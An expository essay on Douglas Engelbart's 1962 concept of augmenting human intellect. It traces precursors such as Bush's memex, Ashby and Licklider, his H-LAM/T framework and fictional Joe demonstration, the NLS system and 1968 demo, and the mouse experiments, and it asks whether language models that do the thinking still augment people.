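# Augmenting human intellect: Douglas Engelbart's program and the "bicycle for the mind"

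## Background: computing in 1960 and language models now

Intelligence augmentation is the use of tools, especially computers, to make people better at thinking. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) gave the fullest early account of the idea. He defined it in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions to it. Steve Jobs, a co-founder of Apple, later expressed a related hope in a famous phrase, calling the computer a "bicycle for the mind". The computers both men knew stored information, did calculations and displayed results, but left most of the thinking to the person. Some computers now write, reason and plan, so it is much less obvious what augmenting a person would involve.

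### Using a computer around 1960

In 1960 a large computer filled a room, and the people who wrote its programs seldom went in. *A Few Words About This Picture*, in the magazine Invention & Technology, describes one such room at North American Aviation in southern California, where engineers developing the Saturn rocket engines used two IBM 7090s. A 7090 performed 50,000 to 100,000 arithmetic operations a second and had about 150 kilobytes of memory. It had no screen, so an operator watched rows of small lights, and a printer produced the results in capital letters only.

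To run a program, a programmer prepared a deck of punched cards. Each card held one instruction, as Fisk recalls in *Programming With Punched Cards*, and a box held about two thousand cards. This was a practical limit on program size, because more than one box was awkward to carry. The programmer handed the deck through a window to an operator, who grouped decks into batches and ran them one after another. At MIT, according to Van Vleck (2025) in *The IBM 7094 and CTSS*, a smaller computer copied the cards to magnetic tape, the large computer read one job at a time and wrote its output to a second tape, and the smaller computer printed the output. The programmer then collected the printout, found the mistake, corrected the deck and resubmitted it.

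McCarthy (1959), in *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709*, told the director of MIT's computing center that long queues kept users waiting between 3 and 36 hours for a result. Because of the wait, a programmer hunting an error would print the contents of perhaps a thousand memory locations to read twenty of them. Nobody could tell beforehand which twenty would matter, and asking for them one run at a time would have taken at least 60 hours. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, estimated that each error usually delayed work by several hours, if not a complete day.

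This made economic sense because the machine's time cost far more than the programmer's. By Invention & Technology's figures, a 7090 rented for about $30,000 a month, or more than $80 an hour, and a programmer who sat at the console to think would have left it idle. McCarthy proposed time-sharing as the remedy, and Corbató's group built an early version. In time-sharing, the computer gives each user a short burst of computation in turn, and returns so quickly (ideally about every fifth of a second) that each user seems to have the whole machine. The experimental system served three people at typewriters while running ordinary batch work in the background. Corbató and colleagues noticed that once users were used to quick answers, a delay of even a fraction of a minute exasperated them.

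Engelbart wanted people to sit at screens connected to a computer and use them to write, draw and arrange their ideas. A writer for Invention & Technology found no record of anyone using an IBM 7090 mainframe even for word processing.

### Douglas Engelbart

Engelbart grew up on a small farmstead near Portland, Oregon, and spent two years in the Philippines as a Navy electronics and radar technician, according to his daughter, Christina Engelbart, in *A Lifetime Pursuit*. He then became an electrical engineer at the Ames Laboratory in California, which later became part of NASA. In early 1951, as he recalls in his 1986 memoir, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, he was newly engaged and looking for a purpose for the rest of his career. He reasoned that the difficulty of a problem for mankind is something like its complexity multiplied by its urgency. Both were rising, and their product was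 growing faster than people's ability to cope. He concluded that the most useful thing a young engineer could do was to improve that ability. He offered no measurements, and called his belief that the gains would be very large an "intuitive conviction". He also pictured himself at a large display console, like the radar consoles he used to service, with other people at their own consoles working on the same material. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, he had read about computers by then but had never seen one.

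Engelbart took a doctorate at Berkeley in 1955 and stayed on to teach, until a colleague warned him that if he kept talking about his "wild ideas" he would remain an acting assistant professor forever. In 1957 he moved to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organization in Menlo Park, and by 1959 he had a small Air Force grant to develop his ideas. He described the work as lonely. Specialists kept interpreting his proposal as part of their own field, and one researcher in information retrieval grew angry when Engelbart would not agree that it was all information retrieval. One government agency turned him down because the Palo Alto area was too far from the centers of computer expertise for him to find programmers.

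### Bush, Ashby and Licklider

The idea of a thinker at a desk with screens had a precedent in the memex, an imaginary desk that Vannevar Bush described in a magazine article, *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945). According to the Computer History Museum, Engelbart read the article that year in the Philippines, while waiting for passage home. Bush, who had coordinated the war work of some six thousand American scientists, complained that research was piling up faster than anyone could use it. His example was Mendel's laws of genetics, which went unnoticed for a generation because the publication did not reach the few people able to grasp and extend it.

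The memex would hold a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens in the desktop. Bush's own contribution was the trail, a named chain of linked items. The owner would bring up two items side by side, tap a key to join them permanently, then join the second to a third. Trails were meant to work like the mind, which moves from one thing to another by association. In a library, each item is filed under one heading, and a reader has to start a new search for the next. Bush imagined a man studying why the short Turkish bow had beaten the English longbow in the Crusades. He links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, and adds a handwritten page of analysis. Years later he calls up the trail in conversation and copies it for a friend.

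Bush wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," but he thought a machine could do any thinking that runs along an accepted groove, including formal logic. The person would still choose what to look at and what to do with it. In the bow story, the owner of the memex makes every link himself and presumably learns something about bows in the process.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), was less concerned with protecting the person's share of the work. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) explains that an amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot by drawing on a reservoir. When a crane driver moves a lever, for example, burning coal supplies the power to lift the load. Ashby's joking example of a basic amplifier is a boy who moves heavy weights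 by getting his father to lift them. Ashby agreed both with the crane's designer, who would say that nothing has multiplied the driver's strength, and with the man loading ships, for whom the gain is real.

He then applied the idea to thinking. He argued that solving a problem is largely, and perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. For example, working out how many apples John has in his sack means picking the right number from all the possible ones. Selection can be measured in bits, and a choice between two options takes one bit. Someone who must correct the temperature of a water bath, up or down, 100 times a day for a year makes 36,500 one-bit choices. If the same person can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, and the thermostat then makes the 36,500 choices, the amplification is about 36-fold. So if intellectual power is the power of appropriate selection, people can amplify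 it as they amplify muscle power.

Ashby sketched such a machine in a chapter of *Automata Studies*, also from 1956. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* compared it to a bulldozer's engine and quoted Ashby's remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The hard part is then selecting the right ones. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives chess as an example. A program whose author has listed all the good moves can play no better than its author, but one that computes alternatives and remembers which succeeded can become better than its author.

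The weakness in Ashby's argument is that it measures only what the person and the machine achieve together. The machine lifts the boy's weights without making him stronger, but Ashby's total would be the same if he had grown stronger.

In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. Licklider, who later funded Engelbart from the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he needed to compare six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also found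 that he chose which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

This is one man's estimate about himself. He gave up the detailed version of the study because keeping records had become the main thing he did, and he hoped, without much confidence, that he was not typical. He concluded that machines could do most of that 85 per cent better than he could if they worked at the pace of a conversation, which existing machines could not do. He asked readers to imagine directing a battle by batch processing. They would formulate the problem today, see a programmer tomorrow, and next week get 47 seconds of calculation and twenty feet of printed numbers.

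Licklider borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. He distinguished it from two other arrangements. In the older one, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", a person supplies all the direction and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the newer one, which Licklider plainly disliked, designers had tried to automate a task completely, had fallen short, and had left people to do whatever the machine could not. Licklider suggested that North might call these systems "humanly extended machines", and wrote that the people in them "are there more to help than to be helped". An observer might have trouble telling the three arrangements apart, since each involves a person working at a machine.

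Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". However long this period lasted, he expected it to be intellectually "the most creative and exciting in the history of mankind".

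### Language models and agents

Sixty-six years later, language models have made it debatable whether Licklider's interim is still running. These are AI systems that have learned from vast amounts of text and that produce text, computer code and reasoning on request. An agent is a language model that plans and carries out many steps of a task with little human direction. It may search for documents, write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

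Licklider thought the gulf between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He observed that people give one another goals, while a programmer had to give a computer the exact course to follow. People can now give a language model a goal in ordinary English, which he would have recognized as a success.

But Licklider's division of labor between people and computers has disappeared along with the obstacle. People were to set the goals, form the hypotheses, vaguely remember a relevant paper from 1947 and judge what the machine produced. A language model can now do all of these jobs, at least in part. Even in 1960, Licklider qualified the first one, writing that people would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years".

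A researcher in his position today could hand the 85 per cent, the converting, plotting and looking things up, to a language model and spend those hours thinking. The researcher could also hand over the other 15 per cent, the thinking itself. The answer might well come sooner and be better, but the researcher might understand the problem no better than before. It is an open question whether a machine used this way still augments human intellect.

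## What Engelbart meant by augmenting human intellect

Whether a researcher who hands over the thinking is still augmented depends on what "augmented" means. Engelbart worked out his meaning in a two-year study. SRI and the Air Force funded it jointly, according to *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*. Parts of his 1962 report on the study are very abstract, and he advised readers who found the theory difficult to skip to a long fictional section in which a friendly user named Joe demonstrates a future system. The fiction deserves as much attention as the theory, because Joe sometimes does things that the theory leaves open.

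### Six kinds of improvement

Engelbart defined augmentation as an increased capability to understand and solve complex problems. He divided this increase into six improvements, three in comprehension and three in solutions. A person may understand a situation faster, understand it better, or reach a useful understanding of a situation that used to be too complex. A person may also find solutions faster, find better ones, or solve problems that had seemed insoluble.

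Engelbart called the increase a "mixture" of the six gains but gave them no weights, so it is unclear whether his definition covers someone who gets better solutions without understanding anything better. His opening sentence joins comprehension and solutions with "and", which suggests that a person needs both. But the comprehension only has to "suit his particular needs", which might be small. This hardly mattered in 1962, because no computer could solve a whole problem for a diplomat or an architect, so anyone who wanted to solve one had to understand it first.

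Engelbart had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, which might last twenty minutes or twenty years. His first illustration is an architect at a screen three feet across, designing a building for a steep hillside. When the architect marks two points, the screen shows the distance and difference in height between them. He specifies a six-inch floor and twelve-inch walls, looks at the result, and moves the whole structure about five feet. The computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also combines the daily movements of everyone who will use the building to show where people will get in each other's way.

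The architect gets a distance at once, which is a faster solution, and sees the planned building from the road, which is better comprehension. The congestion analysis comes close to providing comprehension that was out of reach before, because tracing every occupant's day by hand would have been so laborious. The architect also keeps linked lists of specifications and considerations, which Engelbart described as "the maturing thought behind the actual design". A builder or client can load these lists later and study the reasons for each decision.

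Engelbart expected enormous gains. He doubted that intelligence was the limit on people's intellectual effectiveness, and he saw no reason why work on the whole system could not improve thinking as much as engines had improved travel since "horseback and sailboat days". Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, took the comparison literally and asked whether he could now do in a day what would have taken him four to six months in 1962. In a few domains, such as pure calculation, he thought he could. Otherwise he mostly worked out his ideas as he would have in 1962, with typed notes, pencil and paper, because reference works on the web covered only questions that somebody had already answered. Language models can now answer new questions too, though the person asking may not understand more as a result.

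### Four augmentation means, one system

Engelbart began with how people already cope. He asked readers to imagine someone with the same senses, muscles and brain as theirs, but without their cultural background. This person could not drive through traffic, request a library book, call a committee meeting or type a letter. An organized course of training could teach all of these, but only in small steps that each build on earlier ones. Engelbart called the things this person lacks augmentation means, and put them in four classes:

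- Artifacts are physical objects that people design for comfort, for handling things and materials, or for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides the world into concepts, together with the symbols attached to them. Engelbart included charts, tables and systems of numerals. Arabic numerals usually serve better than Roman ones for a problem with many figures in it, and a graph often serves better than a table.
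- Methodology is the set of methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organizes work toward a goal.
- Training is the conditioning that makes a person skilled enough with the other three for them to work in practice.

Engelbart treated the person and the four means as one unit, which he named the H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Everyone who gets by in a modern society is already part of such a system, even before using a computer. A new artifact has value only through the processes in which somebody uses it, and when a computer replaces older artifacts, the language, methods and training that suited them may no longer suit the computer. Engelbart therefore wanted to redesign the whole system together, as an engineer would.

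Engelbart wrote little about how people would get their training. Sitaker objects that he never explained whether companies would provide it to employees, governments would require it, or users would arrange it themselves. Engelbart gives a partial answer in his fictional account, where Joe mentions sociologists, biologists, lawyers and others who became much better at practical problems after only fifteen hours of instruction, all from the computer. But these people are invented, and Joe does not explain who organized the course. Engelbart also expected users to learn more than the basics. Joe reports that some outsiders think a practical system should not require its users to write programs, and he compares this to expecting people to run a home workshop without knowing how to adjust their tools or change drill sizes.

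### Writing a memo

Engelbart regarded every thought or action as a process made up of smaller processes, down to single pencil strokes, and sorted them by where they happen. Explicit-human processes happen entirely inside a person, while explicit-artifact processes run inside a tool without human intervention. Composite processes combine the two, and he thought nearly everything a person planned to do in a day was composite. In typing, for example, a person chooses a word and moves a finger, and linkages inside the typewriter turn that movement into a mark on the paper.

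Engelbart's worked example is writing a memo, which has five parts: planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing the paper copy and distributing it. Before the writing starts, language already provides the concept of putting information into a formal package and sending it to certain readers for consideration, along with a name for the package. Methodology is how the writer organizes the five parts. If the memo is a paragraph long, the writer can plan, develop and compose it mentally, so the first three parts are explicit-human processes. Producing and distributing the copy require equipment, so they are composite processes.

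For a long memo, by contrast, the writer plans with pencil and paper, drafts, changes the plan and drafts again. All five parts are now composite, and some of them happen several times. Whether composing a text is a human process or a composite one therefore depends on how difficult the text is and what the writer has to work with.

Someone who could do all five parts would still need to choose which to do next and when to stop. Engelbart called this the executive capability. It includes planning, selecting and supervising, and he placed all of the system's methodology in it. (He counted it as the "seventh" capability after listing only five, apparently by mistake.) These choices could come from habit, prejudice or "unconscious dictates" as well as from strategy or learned method.

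Engelbart used the term "direct-contributive" for the processes that an executive process directs. When the telephone rings, picking up the receiver and saying hello are direct-contributive processes. The executive process is understanding what the ringing means, ordering the hand to move and, once the receiver is in place, ordering the greeting. The division repeats at every level. Composing the text contributes to the memo, but it also has an executive side, such as choosing which point to make first. Engelbart compared this to a chain of contractors, each of whom plans a job, then hires and supervises subcontractors who do the same, until somebody at the bottom does the production work.

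Engelbart saw executive work as overhead. He wrote that if the workers at the bottom somehow knew what to do and when, nobody would notice that the contractors had gone. In the H-LAM/T system, one person does every job in the chain, usually without training for most of them. Engelbart therefore expected significant gains even from a computer that helped only with the executive work, because the person would have more time and thought for the contributing work. An agent that plans and carries out a whole task takes over both kinds of work at every level below the one where the person sets the goal.

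### Where the intelligence is

During the study, people joked several times that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term he traced to Ashby. He rejected the term at first because he hoped only to match existing intelligence better to the problems, not to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it on the condition that it did not mean raising "native human intelligence". He wrote that the H-LAM/T system as a whole has the amplified intelligence, and that the language, artifacts, methodology and training are the amplifier.

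Engelbart's argument starts with someone looking inside a computer that does something impressive, to find the source of its intelligence. A programmer can show that the job consists of statements in a programming language, which consist of simpler functions, which consist of basic machine commands. Engineers can trace those commands to the hardware units that carry them out, then to the logic circuits in those units and the transistors in the circuits. Physicists can continue until they reach the limit of what anyone understands. None of these layers contains the intelligence, so Engelbart concluded that it comes from the way the parts are organized, which lets them do more together than the sum of what they do separately. He reasoned that human intelligence must come from nerve cells in a similar way, and that good tools and methods add further layers of organization to those that evolved.

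This is a good reason to credit an ability to a whole system instead of looking for the one part that has it, but it does not help anyone find out which part improved. A system might solve harder problems because the person in it now understands more, or because the artifact now does more and the person does less. In both cases Engelbart could say that the system holds more intelligence. His definition, however, is about a person's capability. The two ideas fit together only if a person's capability means what that person can do as part of the system.

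They would conflict less if much of the system stayed with the person. Artifacts are the only one of the four augmentation means entirely outside the body. A person who loses the computer keeps the concepts, the methods and at least some of the skill, though methods that depend on a computer may be of little use without one.

### Mental structure

Engelbart used the term "mental structure" for the organization of images, associations and concepts in a mind, conscious and unconscious, that gives a person understanding and a basis for judgment, intuition and action. His working assumption was that when a person makes the key decision that solves a complex problem, the decision comes from the state of that person's mental structure at that moment. On this assumption, the purpose of everything the system has done on the problem until then, including every search, list, sketch and draft, was to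 bring the mental structure to that state. Engelbart (1963) softened this claim slightly in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a book chapter based on the report, by applying it to "most of" the system's activity.

Engelbart admitted that he did not know how mental structures form. They might develop like a garden, where people can only plant, weed and wait, like a basketball team, through a great deal of practice, or like a machine, which people assemble from parts to a plan. He thought research could go ahead anyway, as schools do, by trying different experiences and seeing which ones leave people with better understanding.

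Nobody can work directly on the mental structures in another person's head, or even in their own, but Engelbart described an indirect process. People can lay out concepts in an order, show them with symbols on paper or a screen, and rearrange the symbols until the reader understands. Some arrangements of concepts are easier to understand than others, and Engelbart's basic hypothesis was that people could design better ones. The process also forms a loop, because someone with better mental structures can organize more powerful ways of handling symbols, which in turn help to build better mental structures. He complained that most people who thought about computers as aids to the intellect pictured only the first pass through this loop, and he later made the loop the basis of his research plan.

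In the fiction, Joe asks a visitor to develop an argument, and the visitor mumbles enough statements to fill five screens. With Joe's coaching, the visitor deletes, rewords and groups them. They then link one statement to the earlier statements it rests on, and the visitor ranks these by how much each helps in understanding it. The computer can then show only these supporting statements. Once the whole argument is linked this way, the computer can also reverse the links to show what follows from a statement, or draw the argument as a network of dots and lines. The computer does all the moving and drawing, but the visitor has to decide which statements support which, and presumably understands the argument better as a result.

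Engelbart's definition of augmenting human intellect included both comprehension and solutions, but did not say how they were related. He could leave this out because he assumed that the person makes the key decision, and reaches a solution by comprehending the problem. He did not argue for this assumption, and in 1962 he had little reason to. But if a machine makes the key decision, the system can solve the problem without changing the person's mental structure.

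### The writing machine

Engelbart knew from his own work how much effort goes into moving words around. For eight years he had kept his notes on cards with notched edges, one small thought to a card, and pulled out the ones he needed with a sorting needle. In one experiment, he used the cards to prepare a memo on a research project's status and plans. He wrote down each thought as it came and found that the cards fell into three groups: what the memo should achieve, how to organize it, and what it might contain. Each group included both statements he might use and notes on what those statements should take into account. The finished memo would be only one part of a much larger structure.

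The experiment then slowed. Copying and rearranging statements by hand was tedious, and when one statement changed he could not always remember why he had written it that way. Keeping track of the cards left him too little time and thought for the memo. He wanted a device that could copy chosen strings of words from one card to another.

The theoretical part of the report describes a device much like this, an imaginary electric typewriter that prints ordinary letters with a code hidden in the ink and in the shapes of the characters. The writer runs a pen-like reader along any printed line, and the machine types that line again in a new place. The machine changes only one modest ability, copying text.

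Engelbart then traced how faster copying would affect higher-level work. A writer who can copy passages in seconds can make trial drafts from pieces of old ones. The first draft can set down thoughts freely in any order, because they are easy to rearrange later. This lets the writer pursue more complicated lines of thought. Records that are easy to change are also easier to keep up to date, so it becomes worthwhile to maintain special files that feed into current work. With those files, the writer can take on procedures that would have been too much trouble before.

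Effects can also spread downward, when a new high-level ability creates a use for a simple one that nobody had bothered with. Engelbart gave no downward example for the typewriter, but Joe's demonstration seems to include one. Joe's group had good methods for taking a text apart on the screen, linking its statements and substituting their own definitions. These methods made it worth typing long passages from journal articles into the computer word for word, which would otherwise have been pointless, and a keyboard shorthand made the typing bearable.

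The typewriter is a thought experiment, so it cannot show that such changes spread. Engelbart wrote only that copying "could trigger a rather extensive redesign" of how someone works. Computers have since given writers far better means of copying and rearranging than his reading pen. Sitaker calls his own text editor considerably more fluid, yet he found himself thinking much as he would have in 1962. This is only one man's impression, but it suggests that people can adopt a new artifact and leave most of their methods alone. Engelbart expected people to change their habits slowly if the equipment simply arrived on the market, which is why he wanted organized research.

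### The pencil and the brick

The card experiment and the typewriter both rest on the idea that the way people handle symbols affects what they can think. Engelbart described this in four stages. In the first, people handle concepts without symbols. Someone letting a door swing shut, for example, pictures the person behind with hot coffee and sticky pastries, and reaches back to stop the door. In the second, mental symbols make more complex thinking possible. A shepherd who knows the number twenty-seven does not have to remember what each sheep looks like. In the third, marks made with a stick in sand or a pencil on paper help people remember and visualize. In the fourth, which Engelbart proposed, a computer arranges, stores and transforms the symbols in front of a person's eyes. He presented the stages as a historical progression in the report, but by the 1963 version he was calling the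 progression "not necessarily historical".

He then took up a claim by the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf that the structure of a culture's language limits its view of the world. On this view, people find it hard to express concepts for which they have no words, and so tend not to learn much about them. Engelbart considered the objection that a language will develop words for whatever its speakers often need to express, but answered that a language also influences its own development. He argued that English had changed far less since Shakespeare than the world around it, so it was unlikely to be the best possible aid to thought. This argument is weak, because mathematicians and chemists have built new notations since Shakespeare's time without changing everyday English much.

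Engelbart added his own hypothesis, which he called neo-Whorfian. It holds that a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual work both depend, as they evolve, on "the means by which individuals control the external manipulation of symbols". If Whorf was also right that language affects thought, a new tool for handling symbols would affect thought both directly and by changing the language. The hypothesis gave Engelbart a reason to expect computers to do more than speed up paperwork.

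To test it, he first tried to imagine a better tool and its consequences, then found it simpler to study a worse one. He supposed that brains as good as ours might have evolved in a world where the neatest writing tool was as awkward to handle as a brick. He and his colleagues fastened a pencil to a brick, wrote with it, and compared the result with ordinary pencil writing and typing. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise. Anyone who hurried had to write larger, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm.

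From there he speculated about a civilization that had only brick pencils. Its governments and businesses would keep records differently and so would take different forms. People would seldom write out long calculations or careful arguments, and fewer would try out difficult new concepts. Written symbols would probably require less hand movement.

The test supports only the first step of this reasoning, that a clumsy tool makes writing harder. It did not measure whether people who wrote with the brick reasoned worse or chose different ideas to write down. The hypothesis is also about the evolution of a culture, while the test used a few people with no practice. People in a society that wrote with bricks would probably have good memories and might do more of their arguing aloud. Engelbart claimed only some "intuitive substantiation".

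Engelbart left the brick out of the corresponding passage in 1963 but kept another example, a cheap pocket device that could find and display any dictionary definition in under three seconds. He asked how such a device would change people's vocabulary, their willingness to explore other fields, and their schools, but he did not answer these questions. They are also good questions about the phones people now carry.

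Later research supports a narrower version of the hypothesis. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues reported experiments with the Pirahã of the Amazon, whose language has no words for exact numbers. The Pirahã could match a row of objects they could see, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity. Number words seem to help people keep track of exact amounts, but people can notice those amounts without them. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole's 1981 study of the Vai people of Liberia, some of whom learn a local script outside school, counts against the broader claim. Knowing the script did not improve reasoning in general, but it helped on tasks close to what people used it for, such as writing letters. This evidence suggests that a tool for working with symbols improves the particular kinds of thinking that people practice with it. That is less than Engelbart hoped for, but it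 fits his insistence on methodology and training.

### The computer in the executive seat

Engelbart aimed to make people more capable, and he insisted that the work could start at once, without waiting for anyone to "make computers more intelligent or bigger or faster". This was an argument about timing, since he wrote in the same paragraph that improved machines would keep arriving and that designers of augmentation systems would want to use them. People sometimes describe the history of computing as a contest between AI researchers who wanted to replace human thought and Engelbart, who wanted to assist it, but that account is only partly true.

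Engelbart also expected to borrow from AI, which he named, along with psychology, computer programming and several other fields, as a likely source of tools and techniques for his research. He admired the list structures that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had devised for simulating human thought, in which each item stores the location of the next, much as in Bush's trails. He thought programming languages built on such lists, which researchers were using to make computers behave intelligently, would be of considerable value for augmentation. He remarked that, in a sense, "artificial intelligence" had been developing for centuries, because each new language, method or tool had made the combined system of people and their tools more intelligent.

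The architect's computer is a "clerk" that measures, calculates and fetches. By the end of Joe's demonstration, the Clerk (now capitalized) also checks each statement someone adds to an argument against the rest for inconsistency and redundancy, and points out some of its weaknesses. It adds tags to help people, who had previously added tags to help the computer find its way around their work. Joe also mentions a feature that predicts statistically what a user is about to type, so a skilled user can save effort by steering through the predictions. Still, he considers the Clerk much less intelligent than any human assistant the group would hire.

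Joe explains the division of labor by comparing the computer to a workshop assistant who knows all the manuals and follows complicated rules perfectly, but fails at any step that needs "a larger view of the situation". The assistant runs the procedure, stops at each such step to give the inventor enough information to take it, and then continues. Joe adds that these steps often lie in the middle of a routine that neither the inventor nor the assistant has to understand as a whole. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the system's activity exists to develop the person's mental structure, because the inventor contributes judgment at isolated points and may never see how they fit together.

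In one procedure the computer openly directs the work. Joe has described a new category in his work and wants a good name and definition for it, so he starts the procedure and the computer begins asking him questions. At one point it displays a statement with two adjectives below it and a graduated line between them, and Joe looks through his notes and marks a place on the line. The computer chooses each question based on his earlier answers while analyzing what the concept means to him. After a little over a minute it produces suggested names, a chain of associations for remembering one of them, a list of similar categories and a formal definition. Joe remarks that the computer is "now in the executive seat" and that he does not have to remember the rules it is applying.

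In Engelbart's terms, this is a composite process in which the artifact has the executive capability and the person contributes. Joe keeps the executive role one level higher, since he chose to call the procedure and can afterwards take the definition apart and perhaps improve it. But defining a concept takes substantial thought, and Engelbart has a machine direct that thought in a scene he wrote to make augmentation attractive.

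The computer also assesses its users. Joe spends about five minutes of every hour with a program that reviews how he has been working, and he nearly always changes his approach a little afterward because of it. Another program reviews the record of an argument and picks out the steps that contributed most and least to it. Joe's colleagues use this program to score team members, which is apparently good for morale.

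All of this is fiction, and it shows only what Engelbart was willing to count as augmentation. He wrote that developing comprehension and solving problems are both "subject to human motivation, purpose, and will", so he expected people to keep setting the goals. In the work toward those goals, the limit he described was the machine assistant's inability to take a larger view. He gave no rule for which steps a person should keep once a machine could do them.

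## What Engelbart's laboratory built and measured

Users always directed NLS, the oN-Line System that Engelbart's laboratory built. It stored, rearranged and displayed what they wrote, and left every decision about the content to them. In *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968), Engelbart and William English, the laboratory's chief engineer, called the exchange between user and machine a "master-slave" dialogue. They expected question answering to be a significant aid to study, but NLS did not offer it. Haavind (1969) was describing an ambition when he wrote in the magazine *Electronic Design* that the laboratory wanted people to use the computer as an "intellectual partner".

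### Working in NLS

By late 1968, twelve display consoles shared one time-sharing computer at SRI, and ten of them stood in researchers' offices. Each researcher had private files, and the group kept common files on the same disk. The researchers aimed to do all their work on the system, including plans, programs, reports, memos and scratch notes.

Every file was an outline. A writer broke the text into "statements" of any length, each with a number showing its position and level, so 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. Engelbart and English printed their conference paper in this form, with a number on every paragraph. They used this structure because, in Engelbart's earlier theory, ideas form a network but print runs in a line. They wanted a record of how the ideas were related that both the person and the computer could use. A writer could also link statements in different parts of the outline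 by citing a statement's number or name. The name stayed with the statement, even though its number might change when someone rearranged the outline.

This structure let a user display only the top levels of a file, only the first line or two of each statement, or only statements with certain content, such as the word "memory" within four words of "allocation". Users could combine these settings. Someone returning to a long design document could show two levels at one line each, as a table of contents, then pick a heading and open everything beneath it. A skilled user might change the settings several times in a few seconds. Users could also freeze a few statements at the top of the screen while they looked for related ones below. Engelbart and English pointed out that getting a new view of a paper document takes scissors and a stapler, so people rarely do it just to study.

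A command was usually a verb and a noun, each shortened to its first letter, so DW meant "Delete Word". The nouns included whole branches of the outline, which made moving a section about as easy as moving a word. A practiced user gave commands with one hand on the keyset, a device with five piano-like keys pressed in combinations called chords. Five keys allow 31 chords, and the laboratory assigned the letters by counting in binary. D, the fourth letter, was the middle key alone, and W, the twenty-third, was every key but one. The other hand held the mouse, which moved a pointer on the screen. To delete a word, the user struck two chords, pointed at the word and confirmed, without looking away from the text. People tended to switch to the ordinary keyboard, which was faster, for anything longer than about ten characters.

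Groups used the same files in meetings. Up to twenty people sat around a table with six displays in the middle, all showing the same view. One person controlled the system, and the others had mice that moved a large arrow, so they could point at things but not change them.

Engelbart and English reported that people almost always disliked reading numbered statements at first but later came to prefer them. But the people they knew best had built the system and used it daily, and anyone who still disliked it had good reason to work elsewhere.

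### A shopping list in San Francisco

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to more than a thousand people at a computer conference in San Francisco. The event later became known as the "Mother of All Demos". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *The 1968 Demo* divides the film of the event into segments, and the early ones cover editing, jumping between statements and changing views.

In one of his first examples, Engelbart opened a shopping list his wife had supposedly given him for the way home. The items were in no useful order, so he made headings such as produce, moved the items under them, and then hid the items so that only the headings showed. Next he brought up a map of his route home with the stops marked. He pointed at the library's label, and the screen showed a statement about overdue books. Then he went back to the map and checked what he needed at the drugstore.

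The computer moved the text and found the linked statements, while Engelbart decided that bananas were produce and that the list should follow his route. This kind of work had been tedious with his memo cards. But a shopping list is a simple task, and Engelbart was an expert using files he had prepared, so the demonstration showed only that the system worked and that a practiced person could use it very fast. Charles Irby, in the audience, was "completely blown away", and afterwards cornered English and offered to help.

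### Testing the mouse

The laboratory's best-known experiment compared ways of pointing at things on a screen. In *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, English, Engelbart and Berman (1967) tested the mouse against several other devices, including a light pen held up to the screen, two kinds of joystick, a pivoting arm called a Grafacon, and a control moved with one knee. Participants had to select the middle X in a group of X's, and the computer recorded their speed and accuracy.

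McCann reviewed the results in *Graphic Display Interaction* (1978), written for Canada's defence department. For the eight experienced users, the mouse was fastest, followed by the light pen and then the Grafacon. For the three new users, the knee control was fastest, followed by the light pen and the mouse. The mouse had the lowest error rate in both groups, and new users made many errors with the light pen. The joysticks came last in almost every condition.

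These results are weak. The tests included only three beginners, and the experienced users never tried the knee control. English and colleagues published no statistical measures, so a reader cannot tell which differences were due to chance. The joystick also moved the pointer twice as far as the mouse did for the same hand movement, which may have made it harder to control precisely. The researchers warned that their findings applied only to the devices they had tested, some of which were clumsy.

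Engelbart later remembered the result as more decisive than it was. In a recollection reprinted by the Doug Engelbart Institute, he says that the mouse "won in every category", even though nobody had used one before. In fact, the new users were quicker with two other devices. The more careful 1967 paper concluded that the choice of device did not depend on inherent differences in speed and accuracy, and that what else the hand had to do and how easily it could reach the device mattered more.

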